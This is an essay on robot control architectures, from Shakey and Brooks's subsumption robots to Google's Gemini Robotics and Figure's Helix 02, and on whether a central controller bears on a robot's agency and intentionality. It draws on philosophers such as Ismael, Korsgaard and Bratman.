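# Unified control in artificial agents and the attribution of intentionality

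## What would it mean for a robot to have a control centre?

Many processes running at once produce a robot's movements. Some interpret camera images, some work out a sequence of steps, and others set the angle of each joint or keep the machine upright. A robot's control architecture is the arrangement of processes that turns its sensor readings into movements. Only some architectures have one part that directs the rest. Whether this difference matters outside engineering is a question for philosophers of action and mind, who study what it takes for one agent to act and for a state inside that agent to be about something, as a belief about the weather is about the weather.

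Brains also consist of many processes, and the idea that something in them is in charge has become less widely accepted. Ismael's *Self-organization and self-governance* describes a growing presumption, in parts of philosophy and across the sciences, that systems only appear to have central control serving the goals of the whole. This presumption draws on the example of self-organising systems, whose parts produce order by interacting, without pooled information or central direction. If animals work that way, a robot without a central controller may lack nothing that animals have.

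### A robot fetches a cup

Suppose someone tells a household robot to fetch a cup from the kitchen. Three programs control the robot. A slow planner interprets the request and the scene and outputs the steps: walk to the counter, pick up the cup, carry it back. A faster network turns camera images, touch and joint positions into targets for every joint. An even faster controller drives the motors towards those targets and keeps the robot upright. On the way back, the cup starts to slip through the robot's fingers. The robot tightens its grip and stops the cup from slipping before any signal of the slip reaches the planner.

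The cup robot's layout follows the one in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company's announcement of the model that drives its humanoid robot. The planner passes goals, as numerical codes, to a movement network that outputs joint targets 200 times a second. A small balance network then outputs motor commands 1,000 times a second. Fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams and send their readings to the movement network, while the balance network receives only the state of the joints and the motion of the body's base. At these rates, a slip could change the finger targets within about five milliseconds of the readings reaching the movement network, without any change to the planner's goal. The slip is hypothetical, since Figure reports touch-regulated grip on objects such as bottle caps but gives no timings for an object that slides. The example also doesn't depend on how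 reliable Figure's robot is. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company published neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind its footage.

The layers are there for speed. Large models that link images with language are general but slow, and networks that drive movement directly are fast but narrow. Figure's *Helix* announces an earlier version of the system, which pairs one of each for this reason. Other builders divide the work differently. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes a humanoid with one control subsystem for the legs and another for the arms.

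Who or what tightened the grip? The movement network changed the finger targets, and the balance network sent the commands that closed the fingers. The planner had set the goal that put a cup in the hand, at the owner's request. An ordinary speaker would just say that the robot did it. Philosophers would use the term "locus of agency" for whatever an action is properly credited to, which may be a part, the whole system or a group. Another possible answer is that nobody tightened anything and the fingers merely closed.

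### Acting and being moved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. It adds that, in a very broad sense, agency is everywhere, because things act on one another wherever there are causes. That sense is too broad to be useful for robots. The encyclopedia's *Action* entry draws narrower distinctions. A fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that the fire does not, and a long tradition sets apart what humans do intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. In the sense useful for the cup robot, which is close to the cat's, an agent is a system that does things rather than one to which things merely happen.

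The difference between doing something and having it merely happen is clearest when the movement is the same. A woman's arm may go up because she raises it or because someone tickles her in her sleep. Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that the arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. In *On Being Someone*, Ismael contrasts winking with blinking and diving with falling, then asks where the "I" that does the choosing is supposed to be. Similarly, a child could squeeze the robot's fingers shut around the cup, leaving them where the slip response would have put them, but only the slip response could count as something the robot did. Philosophers dispute what makes the difference, though many look for it in causes such as beliefs and intentions.

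We usually attribute an action to the whole agent. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, holds that agents, rather than their parts, perform intentional actions. It is the pianist who plays the sonata, not her motor cortex, although a neurologist could describe the playing without mentioning her. Philosophers call explanations in terms of the whole agent "personal" and those in terms of its parts "subpersonal", but "agent-level" and "sub-agent" fit machines better. "The robot gripped harder because the cup was slipping" is an agent-level explanation, since it appeals to what the whole robot perceives and pursues. "The fingertip readings changed and the network output new targets" is a sub-agent explanation, since it appeals to the workings of the parts. Both may be true of the same event. The sub-agent explanation certainly applies to this robot, but it is harder to say whether the agent-level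 one is more than a convenient way of talking.

### States that are about something

When we talk about "what the whole agent perceives and pursues", we already assume that some of its states are about things, a property philosophers call intentionality. In *Intentionality*, the philosopher Speaks (2007) gives examples: a belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about South Bend, the blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. Something can also purport to be about a thing that does not exist, as the name "Zeus" does. If the cup robot reaches for a reflection in the oven door, the state that guides the reach may likewise purport to be about a cup, even though no cup is there.

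An intention is narrower than intentionality. It is a state of being committed to doing something, such as finishing an article by the end of the month. Intentions have intentionality because they are about what the agent is going to do, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears, and Speaks regards intentions as no more essential to intentionality than any of these. Intentions differ from the others because they involve commitment. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) entry says that an intention is more than the strongest desire, since a man may want tea more than anything else and still not have settled on making it. Figure reports that its robot keeps track of its task over four minutes and 61 separate actions. This looks a little like commitment, but persistence isn't enough to show it, since a kitchen timer also keeps running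 until it is done.

A robot could have states that are about cups without intending anything, but intending to fetch a cup requires a state that is about something. Discussions of machine "intentionality" often slide from the claim that a machine has states about things to the more ambitious claim that it has intentions. Evidence for the first claim does not by itself support the second.

The fuel gauge's needle is about petrol only because people built it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without depending on a user or interpreter for its meaning. Beliefs are the usual example, since the driver's belief that the tank is empty is about the tank whether or not anyone interprets it. The intentionality of the planner's internal code for "cup" could be either derived or original. Engineers trained the planner and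 can say what the code stands for, as they can for the gauge, but the code also steers a body towards actual cups without anyone reading it. Deciding which of these facts matters requires a theory of meaning.

### Place, function and standpoint

In the simplest sense, a control centre is a part or process that pools information from the rest of the system and directs what the whole system does. People who look for one may be looking for a place, a function or a standpoint, and the cup robot can have some of these without the others.

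Ismael's question about where the choosing "I" might be is a request for a component that takes in signals and sends out commands. The brain seems to have none. *On Being Someone* describes complex networks of neurons, with no indivisible thing that receives signals from the senses and orchestrates movement. The cup robot's movement network is a better candidate, since it takes in every onboard sensor and outputs a target for every joint. But the planner selects the task, and it does not receive the fingertip readings. Anyone who wants to identify a single centre therefore has to decide whether bringing information together matters more than setting goals.

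The function of a control centre is to pool information and settle conflicts so that the whole system does one thing at a time. In a robot, movements can conflict. Figure notes that lifting an object shifts the balance and stepping forward changes the reach, so reaching for a cup may tip the robot over unless it adjusts. Many parts can share the work of control. Ismael describes a ship that locates itself on a map and steers by it, where "the ship" includes the crew, the instruments and the computers. No crew member has a plan for the whole ship. Each follows a simple script, looking after one piece of equipment or passing on one piece of information, and the map pools their contributions. Ismael calls a system self-governing if it uses the pooled information of its parts to decide for the whole. In the cup robot, as on the ship, several parts perform this function together. The planner sets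 the goal, the movement network combines sight with touch and coordinates arms with legs, and the balance network corrects the result.

A robot's commands can also all leave from one place without anything there coordinating them. Suppose all three programs run on one computer in the robot's chest, but the links between them are cut. Every command still leaves from that computer, but the planner's steps never reach the arm and the arm's targets never reach the motors, so the robot topples or stands still next to the counter.

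The standpoint is the hardest of these to pin down. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard asks what makes someone one agent at a given moment and finds two practical grounds. One is close to the function just described. If the two halves of a person's brain disagreed and sent the limbs conflicting orders, the person would have to resolve the conflict somehow, because she has only one body to act with. The other ground is the point of view from which a person deliberates. Even if her strongest desire always wins, someone making up her mind regards herself as something over and above her desires, choosing among them for reasons. Korsgaard adds that no separately existing entity has to underlie this point of view, so a standpoint doesn't need a location either. A later cup robot might really deliberate even with its planner in a data centre and its reflexes in its wrists.

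The present robot gives no sign of deliberating. Because it has only one body, its architecture has to settle conflicts. A changed touch reading makes its fingers close, but nothing in the robot treats the slip as a reason to close them. O'Brien raises a similar doubt about an imagined computer. It has states that carry information and states that work like desires, and chance affects whether a built-in desire takes effect, so neither its designer nor its surroundings wholly determine what it does. O'Brien still finds it unclear that the computer "itself exercises control". Some philosophers reply that control is just the right causal route from an agent's states to its behaviour, and on their view the computer might lack only a richer set of states. The doubt at least shows that settling conflicts is different from having a standpoint, even if one turns out to grow from the other.

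The answer to the question about the grip depends on what "centre" means. If it means a place, the centre is the movement network. If it means a function, the three networks perform it together. If it means a standpoint, then strictly speaking the robot tightened its grip only if it has one.

### From control to intentionality, and back

People draw two conclusions about minds from facts about control. The sufficiency inference is that a robot with a control centre has intentionality because of it. The necessity inference is that a robot without a control centre cannot have intentionality, however well it performs tasks such as fetching cups. Each has a more ambitious version that replaces "has states that are about things" with "acts with intentions". Both inferences have to concern original intentionality. If derived intentionality counted, the necessity inference would fail because a fuel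 gauge has derived intentionality but no control centre, and the sufficiency inference would be trivial because anyone can assign meanings to a controller's states.

The sufficiency inference fails if even one system has a control centre but no states that are about anything in their own right. A heating controller might be such a system. It pools the thermometer readings from every room and, when the boiler cannot heat them all, selects which room gets the heat. If its states stand for temperatures only because engineers read them that way, it is a counterexample. But some theories of meaning are broad enough to count the controller as having original intentionality, and anyone who holds one of them will reject the counterexample. The necessity inference would fail if a system without a control centre had states that were about something in their own right.

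How vulnerable the two inferences are depends on what "centre" means. If it means a place where everything meets, neither looks promising. A fuse box is such a place, but its states mean nothing. People have original intentionality if anything does, and their brains seem to contain no such place. If "centre" means a standpoint, the sufficiency inference is safe but nearly uninformative. A robot that weighs reasons already has states about those reasons, so nobody could establish the standpoint first and infer the intentionality afterwards. The necessity inference is a stronger claim on that reading, and O'Brien's discussion of bees suggests how it might be wrong. She grants, for the sake of argument, that a bee's states are about nectar because they vary reliably with it. She still doubts that the bee is an intentional agent, since the bee she imagines keeps trying to fly at nectar behind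 a barrier it cannot pass. Anyone who accepts both points accepts that states can be about something without an agent in control.

The remaining option is to define a control centre by its function, which is where most real robots differ from one another. On this definition, the inference that a control centre is sufficient for intentionality is neither empty nor obviously false. Even if a counterexample refuted it, pooled control might still be evidence of intentionality, just as a fever is evidence of infection although some fevers have other causes and some infections bring no fever.

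## How have robots been coordinated with and without a central controller?

Robot builders have disagreed since the 1960s about whether one part should both pool information and settle conflicts, and some have built robots in which no part pools information. Their designs still include most of the options for a machine like the cup robot.

### Shakey and the stale plan

Between 1966 and 1972, a team at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes around a few specially prepared rooms. It had a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and a radio link connected it to a computer too big for it to carry. Roboticists now call its approach "sense, plan, act".

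Programs turned the camera images and other readings into a world model, a set of statements in formal logic such as "box 1 is in room 2" and "door 3 joins room 2 to room 4". Given a goal, such as having box 1 in room 4, a planner named STRIPS searched for actions that would achieve it. STRIPS described every action by what had to be true beforehand and what the action would make true or false. For example, going through door 3 from room 2 requires the robot to be in room 2, deletes the statement that it is there and adds the statement that it is in room 4. The planner looked for an action that would bring the model closer to the goal, and treated any unmet requirement of that action as a further goal. An execution program then passed the completed sequence of steps to the routines that drove the wheels.

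Shakey has a control centre in the functional sense. Its world model combines the sensor data, and its planner settles conflicts before the robot moves, because a valid plan contains no step that an earlier step has made impossible.

A plan is valid only if the world matches the model. STRIPS assumed that an action changed only what its description listed. If somebody moved a box while the planner was still searching, the plan sent the robot to where the box had been. Shakey's own movement could also make a plan fail, because the robot estimated its position by counting wheel turns, and every wheel slip added to the error until the camera took a new fix on a landmark.

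The team knew about this problem and partly fixed it in the execution program. Before each step, the program checked which parts of the plan still had their requirements met, so it could skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. But it checked the requirements against its model of the room, so if no sensor had observed a box since it moved, the program still used the box's old position. A cup robot with this design would have to add the slip to its model before responding, and by then the cup would probably have broken.

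### Brooks and Connell do without a model

In 1986 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, proposed dividing control by activity instead of by stage. His subsumption architecture consists of layers that all run at once, each with its own route from sensors to motors. The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It uses sonar to move the robot away from nearby objects, and it halts the robot if something is directly ahead. A second layer makes the robot wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds. A third makes it explore by steering it towards open space in the distance.

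The wiring between layers resolves conflicts. A higher layer can suppress a lower layer's signal, replacing it with its own for a fixed time, or inhibit the signal, which blocks it. The wandering layer combines the lowest layer's push with the new heading and sends the result to the motors in place of the lowest layer's own retreat command. The emergency halt still works, and when the higher layer stops sending signals, the lower layer's signals get through again. Nothing compares the options while the robot is running, because the designer fixed the priorities when connecting the wires.

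The layers don't pool information either. Each layer reads only the sensors it needs. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018), in *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, trace the idea to the simple light-seeking machines that Grey Walter built around 1950. They quote Brooks's conclusion that it is better "to use the world as its own model". A layer that keeps sensing the box stores no record of it that could go out of date.

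Brooks's student Jonathan Connell took the approach furthest with Herbert, a robot that collected empty drink cans from the offices of the MIT laboratory. One set of behaviours found a can with a laser and drove the robot until its arm faced the can. The arm's own behaviours monitored the wheels and started the reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the first set. Sensors on the hand guided the fingers to either side of the can. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, and once it had closed, the arm drew back and the robot took the can away.

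No part of Herbert contained the sequence of looking for a can, finding one and fetching it, although anyone watching would describe its behavior that way. The arm started reaching when the wheels stopped, without needing a message from the can-finder, so the coordination depended on physical events outside the circuits. If a person put a can in Herbert's hand, the fingers closed and the arm drew back just as if the robot had found the can itself. Presumably the arm would also have started reaching if the wheels had stopped for some unrelated reason.

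A machine can even coordinate its movement without a controller. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a two-legged machine, which Tad McGeer built and reported in 1990, that walks down a slope without sensors, motors or electronics. The lengths of its legs and the distribution of its mass coordinate its steps. They add that most problems in the real world require active control, and that machines built only from direct links between sensing and movement are stuck in the "here-and-now", unable to learn from experience or predict what will happen next.

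Herbert fetches cans without a control centre, but that alone doesn't make it a counterexample to the necessity inference. Its states would also have to be about cans in their own right, and fetching doesn't establish that. Brooks allowed his modules to have internal states but argued against calling them representations, so someone who agrees with him can't easily use Herbert to show that a robot without a centre represents cans. Herbert does show that orderly, apparently purposeful behaviour is poor evidence of a centre.

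### Planners return, with "intentions"

Subsumption worked well for avoiding obstacles but much less well for tasks with many steps. By the early 1990s, several groups had settled on a compromise with three layers. A controller links sensors to motors in fast loops and stores almost no information about the past. A sequencer records what the robot has done so far and switches the controller's loops on and off as steps succeed or fail. A deliberator handles planning, which is slower.

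Systems with these layers differ in which layer is in charge. In some, the deliberator writes a plan and the sequencer carries it out. In Erann Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer runs the robot and requests a plan from the deliberator when it needs one, but it doesn't have to follow that plan. The sequencer's memory and the deliberator's model each hold part of the information. The sequencer settles most conflicts because it determines which loops are active, but the robot can make an emergency stop without a planner's approval. The cup robot is divided into a slow planner and faster networks for the same reason, although its builders trained the networks instead of writing out their rules.

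Belief-desire-intention systems reached a similar compromise from the direction of philosophy. They borrow from Bratman's account of intention as commitment, and an early example, the Procedural Reasoning System, controlled Flakey, one of Shakey's successors at the same institute. Such a program keeps a list of beliefs, a list of goals, a library of ready-made plans and a structure labelled "intentions". Suppose that it controls the cup robot:

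1. The program updates its beliefs from the sensors, and now has the entry "cup on counter".
2. It finds the plans in its library that serve the goal "owner has cup" and fit those beliefs.
3. It selects one plan and places it in the intention structure.
4. It carries out the next step of that plan, then returns to the beliefs.

The program pools information in a list of beliefs and settles conflicts through the procedure that selects plans. Unlike Shakey's planner, it can react between any two steps.

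Calling part of a program "intentions" doesn't settle whether the robot intends to fetch the cup. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to explain. He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did what the old name suggested. The "intentions" structure does fairly well on this test. Under any name, an entry in it persists while the program works on other things, prompts a search for the means to carry it out, and can rule out options that conflict with it. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who developed the theory of these systems, distinguished degrees of commitment. A "blindly committed" program keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, while a "single-minded" one also gives up when it believes success is impossible.

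So the structure plays much of the role that Bratman gives to intention. But the test does not address what "cup" means. If we rename every "cup" in the program as "G0035", it will run exactly as before, and nothing in the selection procedure makes G0035 stand for cups. Perhaps the camera's link to actual cups does that. But the same procedure could run on a desktop computer, using facts that somebody types in, and its entries would then seem to be about cups only because the typist meant them that way. This is a problem for the sufficiency inference, because both programs have the same control centre.

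### A selector that doesn't plan

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, proposed that the vertebrate brain has a central device that settles conflicts but need not plan anything. Systems in different parts of the brain compete for the same muscles, and the basal ganglia, a group of interconnected structures deep in the brain, would act as a switch between them.

A central switch saves wiring. If each of 100 competing systems had to inhibit every other directly, the brain would need 9,900 connections. With a switch, it needs 200, one in and one out for each system. The basal ganglia suit this role because their output constantly inhibits the systems that produce movement. They select an action by lifting this inhibition from one system and keeping it on the others.

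Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, tested the hypothesis on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 60 millimetres across with a gripper. They based the task on the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. The rat hugs the walls at first, then later ventures out, takes food and carries it to a sheltered corner. The robot's walled arena was 55 centimetres square, with small cylinders as food and lamps marking two "nest" corners.

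Five behaviours competed for its motors: seeking a cylinder, picking one up, seeking a wall, following a wall and depositing a cylinder. Each calculated its own urgency, or salience, and this number was its bid for control. For wall-seeking the formula was

salience = 0.25 + 0.18 × fear − 0.12 × wall + 0.14 × gripper

"Fear" and "hunger" are numbers. Fear starts at 1 and declines with time, while hunger grows until the robot deposits a cylinder. "Wall" and "gripper" are +1 if the robot detects a wall or holds an object, and −1 if not. When a trial begins with no wall in range and the gripper empty, wall-seeking therefore scores 0.41. Cylinder-seeking, which depends mostly on hunger, scores 0.27, so the robot looks for a wall.

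About seven times a second, a simulation of the basal ganglia's circuits took in the five bids and returned five levels of inhibition, which gated the commands from the behaviours. The robot then executed the sum of the commands that got through, so if two gates were partly open, it acted on two behaviours' commands at once.

This seldom caused trouble with the standard settings. Over five trials of five minutes, 84% of the competitions ended with one gate fully open and the rest shut. In the others, the robot either moved at reduced strength or did nothing. It avoided the open floor, then found cylinders and carried them to the nest. No part of the robot stored this sequence. Each action changed what the robot sensed, which changed the bids. Prescott and colleagues compare this with a toad catching prey, which turns, approaches, fixates and snaps, but skips or repeats steps depending on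 where the prey goes. They don't rule out a hierarchy in real brains, but they argue that a tidy sequence of actions is not enough to prove that there is one.

The robot also tended to persist with its current behaviour. On the published weights, cylinder-seeking should overtake wall-following after about 30 seconds if a wall stays in range, but in the trial the paper describes in detail, the robot followed the wall until the 52nd second. A feedback loop strengthened the input of the selected behaviour, so another behaviour had to be clearly ahead to displace it. Picking up a cylinder required an additional mechanism because the robot had to back away to lower its arm and could then no longer detect the cylinder. The pickup behaviour therefore added a "busy signal" to its own bid for control until it had finished. This single added number served one function of an intention by keeping the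 robot on course after the original prompt had gone.

Then the team raised all five bids by 0.4. This did not change the order of the bids at any moment, so it would not have affected a rule that the highest bid wins, but it did affect the simulated circuit. In five trials of two minutes each, the robot never got a cylinder to the nest. When it backed away from a cylinder and lost sight of it, the bid for cylinder-seeking rose, and both gates opened together. This weakened the feedback to the pickup behaviour, which reset its internal clock and cancelled the busy signal. Cylinder-seeking took over, the robot drove forward and found the same cylinder, and the cycle began again.

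The inhibition also depends on dopamine, a chemical that changes how strongly the basal ganglia respond to their inputs. The 2006 experiments held its simulated level at 0.2. In Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated dopamine modulation of a neurorobotic model of the basal ganglia*, the same team varied it:

| Simulated dopamine | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| 0.03 to 0.12 | Moved slowly or not at all, and failed every trial |
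| 0.15 and 0.18 | Succeeded in some trials |
| 0.20 to 0.28 | Avoided open space and then foraged successfully in all 30 trials |
| 0.31 to 0.43 | Mostly mixed results, as losing behaviours distorted the winner's movements |
| 0.46 | Failed every trial |

At 0.03 the robot stood still for an average of 38 seconds per two-minute trial, although its simulated drives were strong enough that it should have moved. At 0.12 it often gripped a cylinder but failed to raise its arm again. Its sensors then registered the arm as an obstacle, and it circled slowly until the trial ended.

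Very high dopamine made the robot switch between behaviours much more often, only partly because of the selector itself. The extra switching disappeared when Prescott and colleagues let only the winning behaviour drive the motors. With several gates open, the robot had been making movements that no single behaviour had commanded. These movements changed what it sensed next, for instance by making it lose the wall, which changed the next round of bids.

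The experiments give the hypothesis limited support because they show that a circuit with this wiring can select actions for a physical robot, but not that brains select actions this way. The researchers chose the weights by hand and tuned them while watching the robot, and only the selector imitated biology. Other kinds of selection may exist alongside this one, as acknowledged in the 2024 paper.

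Each behaviour combines sensor readings with drives to make its bid, but the selector receives only the bids, which matters for the question of intentionality. Prescott and colleagues point out that it can choose between behaviours by their urgency alone, without any information about what each one does. If an engineer replaced the five behaviours with five ways of sorting parcels that produced the same bids, every state of the selector would be the same. So if anything in the Khepera is about cylinders, the selector isn't what makes it so. A defender of the sufficiency inference could answer that a true control centre must pool more than five numbers. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the claim that settling conflicts is enough.

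### Robots that model their own control

None of the designs so far requires the robot to keep track of how well it is controlling itself, but more recent architectures do. Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, begin with an inline skater who crosses rough ground without changing technique because she still feels in control, but slows down or starts to walk when she no longer does. They wanted an artificial agent to switch strategies for a similar reason.

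Kahl and colleagues' architecture has two layers. The sensorimotor layer predicts the effects of each movement and compares them with what happens. The cognitive layer selects strategies and keeps estimating how well its own control is going. The results of these evaluations, which Kahl and colleagues call a "sense of control", are fed back into the system. If the predictions have been accurate, a surprising reading changes the next prediction less than it would after a run of errors. A series of slips could lower the cup robot's estimate until the robot stopped trying to walk and hold the cup at the same time.

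Kahl and colleagues tested the model in simulated situations that varied in predictability. The right balance between the layers depended on the situation, and the sense of control helped to set that balance. They do not claim to have modelled subjective experience. They also don't put a single controller in charge, because they take human action to depend on several distributed levels of regulation. Their agent gains information about its own performance, which a system can use without any one part directing the whole.

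Several research groups have built other pieces of a self-model into robots. Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska (2024) review examples in *Understanding the sense of self through robotics*, including a star-shaped robot that continually modelled its own body and the child-sized humanoid iCub, which researchers have used to study body maps and autobiographical memory. They treat the self as a cluster of separable subsystems that is also "a constructed whole". On this view, a robot with the right sensors, motors and layered predictive models could come to distinguish itself from its surroundings, and its own effects from other events, even though no single component is the self.

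There is better evidence for the separate capacities than for a unified self. Building a body map in one robot and a memory of past episodes in another doesn't show that the two would combine into one point of view, and Prescott and colleagues present the unified self as a hypothesis to test with robots. A robot can also have a self-model without self-control. If an engineer cut the link from the model to the motors, the robot could still track its arm accurately, but the model would no longer influence how the arm moved.

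Even the best of these models covers little of the robot. Robots commonly sense the positions of their joints, but the review finds hardly any research on robots sensing their internal condition, as animals do when they are hungry or short of breath. Few robots have artificial skin, so their models of the body's boundary are also incomplete. The Khepera's "hunger" was a number that rose at every time step and returned to zero when a cylinder reached the nest, and it was unrelated to the robot's power supply.

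## Which part is in charge in the learned robots of 2025 and 2026?

Robot builders have gone back to putting a planner above faster controllers. The planner is now a large model that interprets images and language. Below it is usually a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and instructions to robot movements. Google DeepMind and Figure connect these parts differently, and which part is in charge is clearer in Google's robots than in Figure's.

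### Google's orchestrator and its tool

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of September 2025, which consists of two models. The orchestrator receives the user's request and images of the scene, and plans the task. The vision-language-action model, or action model, moves the robot. The orchestrator calls the action model as a tool, much as it calls web search, and sends it instructions for each step in ordinary sentences.

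Suppose a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London:

1. The orchestrator looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, with the user's permission, and works out which clothes suit the trip.
2. It sends the action model an instruction, such as to pack the rain jacket.
3. The action model divides this into movements that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe. It may divide those further, into steps such as closing the gripper.
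4. The orchestrator checks whether the step has succeeded, then sends the next instruction or revises the plan.

The action model does some planning of its own. Before it moves, it can write short notes in English, which the team calls "thinking" and which become part of its input. In one run, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The action model, rather than an orchestrator, then set a new goal in its next note, which was to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

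### Replacing the orchestrator

The team tested how much the orchestrator contributes on eight long tasks, using two types of two-armed robot. Three of the tasks, including one about a nut allergy, required a web search. Two others required the robot to remember how a scene looked and restore it later. Putting blocks in a drawer took nine steps. The main score measured progress, giving credit for partly completed tasks.

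The action model on its own, with its thinking steps switched on, scored 44% at most. With the orchestrator, the robot often scored close to 80%. This gap probably exaggerates the benefit of having a part in charge, because the action model is smaller than the orchestrator and built mainly to produce movements. Only the orchestrator could search the web, so without it the robot also lacked information that three of the tasks required.

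Swapping the orchestrator for a different one is a better test, because the action model stays the same. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model without the extra training in physical and spatial reasoning. On the more complex tasks, the specialised orchestrator made nearly twice as much progress. The team also sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Specialised orchestrator |
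|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 percentage points between the two totals. The same action model also failed less often under the specialised orchestrator, perhaps because it received instructions that were easier to carry out.

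In separate tests on jobs such as sorting clothes by colour, the team switched off the action model's thinking, and the robot made noticeably less progress. The team's explanation is that thinking splits one hard translation into two easier ones, from the instruction to a short step and from that step to a movement. If so, planning helps in the action model as well as in the orchestrator. Google's researchers ran all of these tests themselves, though they alternated between versions on the same robot to keep the comparisons fair.

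### Figure's three networks

In January 2026, Figure announced Helix 02, the basis for the cup robot. Figure calls Helix 02's three networks System 2, System 1 and System 0.

| Network | Inputs | Outputs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (System 2) | Camera images and language | Numerical codes for goals | 7 to 9 times a second in the 2025 version |
| Movement network (System 1) | The planner's codes, head and palm cameras, fingertip sensors, joint positions | A target for every joint | 200 times a second |
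| Balance network (System 0) | Joint targets, state of the joints, motion of the body's base | Motor commands | 1,000 times a second |

In the 2025 version, Figure ran the planner and the movement network as separate processes on separate processors inside the robot. The planner kept overwriting one list of numbers in shared memory, and the movement network read the latest list. At the published rates, the movement network produced 22 to 29 outputs for each update from the planner.

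No engineer chose what the numbers in Figure's code would stand for. Figure trained the two networks together, so movement errors also led to corrections in the planner, and the code became whatever helped the robot move correctly. People can't check this code just by reading it, as they can with Google's instruction to pack a rain jacket, where any reader could notice the wrong garment.

Figure describes Helix 02 as "a single neural system", and The Decoder also calls it a single neural network before listing its three tiers. That description fits the product better than the way it runs, because the networks work at different speeds from different inputs, and Figure trained the balance network entirely in simulation. A shared name, or even a shared training process, doesn't show that one part directs the rest.

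Figure reports its own performance results. The company believed its four-minute dishwasher demonstration was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously, but The Decoder pointed out that nobody could tell how the robot would manage in a different kitchen. Helix 2.5, which Figure presented in September 2026, addresses that doubt. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure tested it in 30 homes where the company had collected no data. The robot had to finish the whole task to succeed, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. When folding a towel, for instance, it had three minutes to bring the four corners within about an inch of one another.

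The robot succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a network with the same architecture that had not first been trained on recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed. Even if they are accurate, they show the effect of the training data, not of any component. Figure's announcements of Helix and Helix 02 contain no test like Google's, in which engineers removed or replaced one of the networks.

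### Four ways to look for the part in charge

To find the part in charge, we can ask which part sets the goal, where information comes together, which part can stop another, and what still works when a part is missing. If a single component is the control centre, the answers should all point to it.

In both systems, a person usually provides the overall goal and the planner breaks it into smaller ones. The instruction can leave many details unspecified. The user who asked for a packed suitcase never mentioned a rain jacket. When someone told a Helix robot in 2025 to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus and used the closer hand. The lower parts can set goals too, as the action model did when the bottle fell.

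A person can also set the goal long before the robot moves. For the home tests of Helix 2.5, Figure specified each task through additional training data and used one fixed version of the network for each, so the task of making beds was built into the weights of the network used for it. In the 2025 version, the link between words and movements was partly artificial, because people operated the robots remotely and a separate model then used the recordings to generate an instruction that might have led to each action.

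Robots also don't always follow instructions. Google used 1,500 purpose-written prompts to test whether people can talk a robot into doing something dangerous. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Google gave Gemini Robotics ER 2, an orchestrator released in July 2026, a safety score of 73.5%. The orchestrator therefore has some influence over which requests the robot carries out, although its engineers trained it to have that influence. A user who orders a robot to pack a suitcase isn't the one who packs it, just as a person who asks a friend for tea isn't the one who fetches it.

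These robots combine information in more than one place. Google's orchestrator combines the request, the web results and the images. The action model also receives images, but the weather forecast reaches it only as an instruction to pack a jacket. In Helix 02, the movement network combines sight, touch and joint positions, while the planner interprets the language. Helix may also combine information over time below the planner. Figure's *Scaling Helix*, about parcel-handling robots, explains that a record of recent states keeps the policy from losing track of what it was doing. That record and more frequent replanning let the robot correct itself mid-movement when a package shifts, and force readings let it detect contact and adjust.

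Google's orchestrator can stop the action model by ending a step or withholding the next one. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the orchestrator halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, adds that Google measures whether the orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also mentions low-level safety systems, for example to avoid collisions, so the orchestrator isn't the only safeguard. The action model has no comparable power over the orchestrator.

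This supervision matters because the action models still fail often. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports Google's own figures for the 2026 action model, which picked objects from a table with 68.4% accuracy and from the floor with 45.7%. If failures were independent and the orchestrator never checked or retried, the robot would complete three table pick-ups in a row only about 32% of the time.

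But the orchestrator's checks are also fallible. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time. When it had to identify when something happened, such as a cup becoming full, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A cup dropped from a height of one metre hits the floor in less than half a second. Control at this level is useful for deciding when to begin the next step, but a faster system has to maintain the robot's grip.

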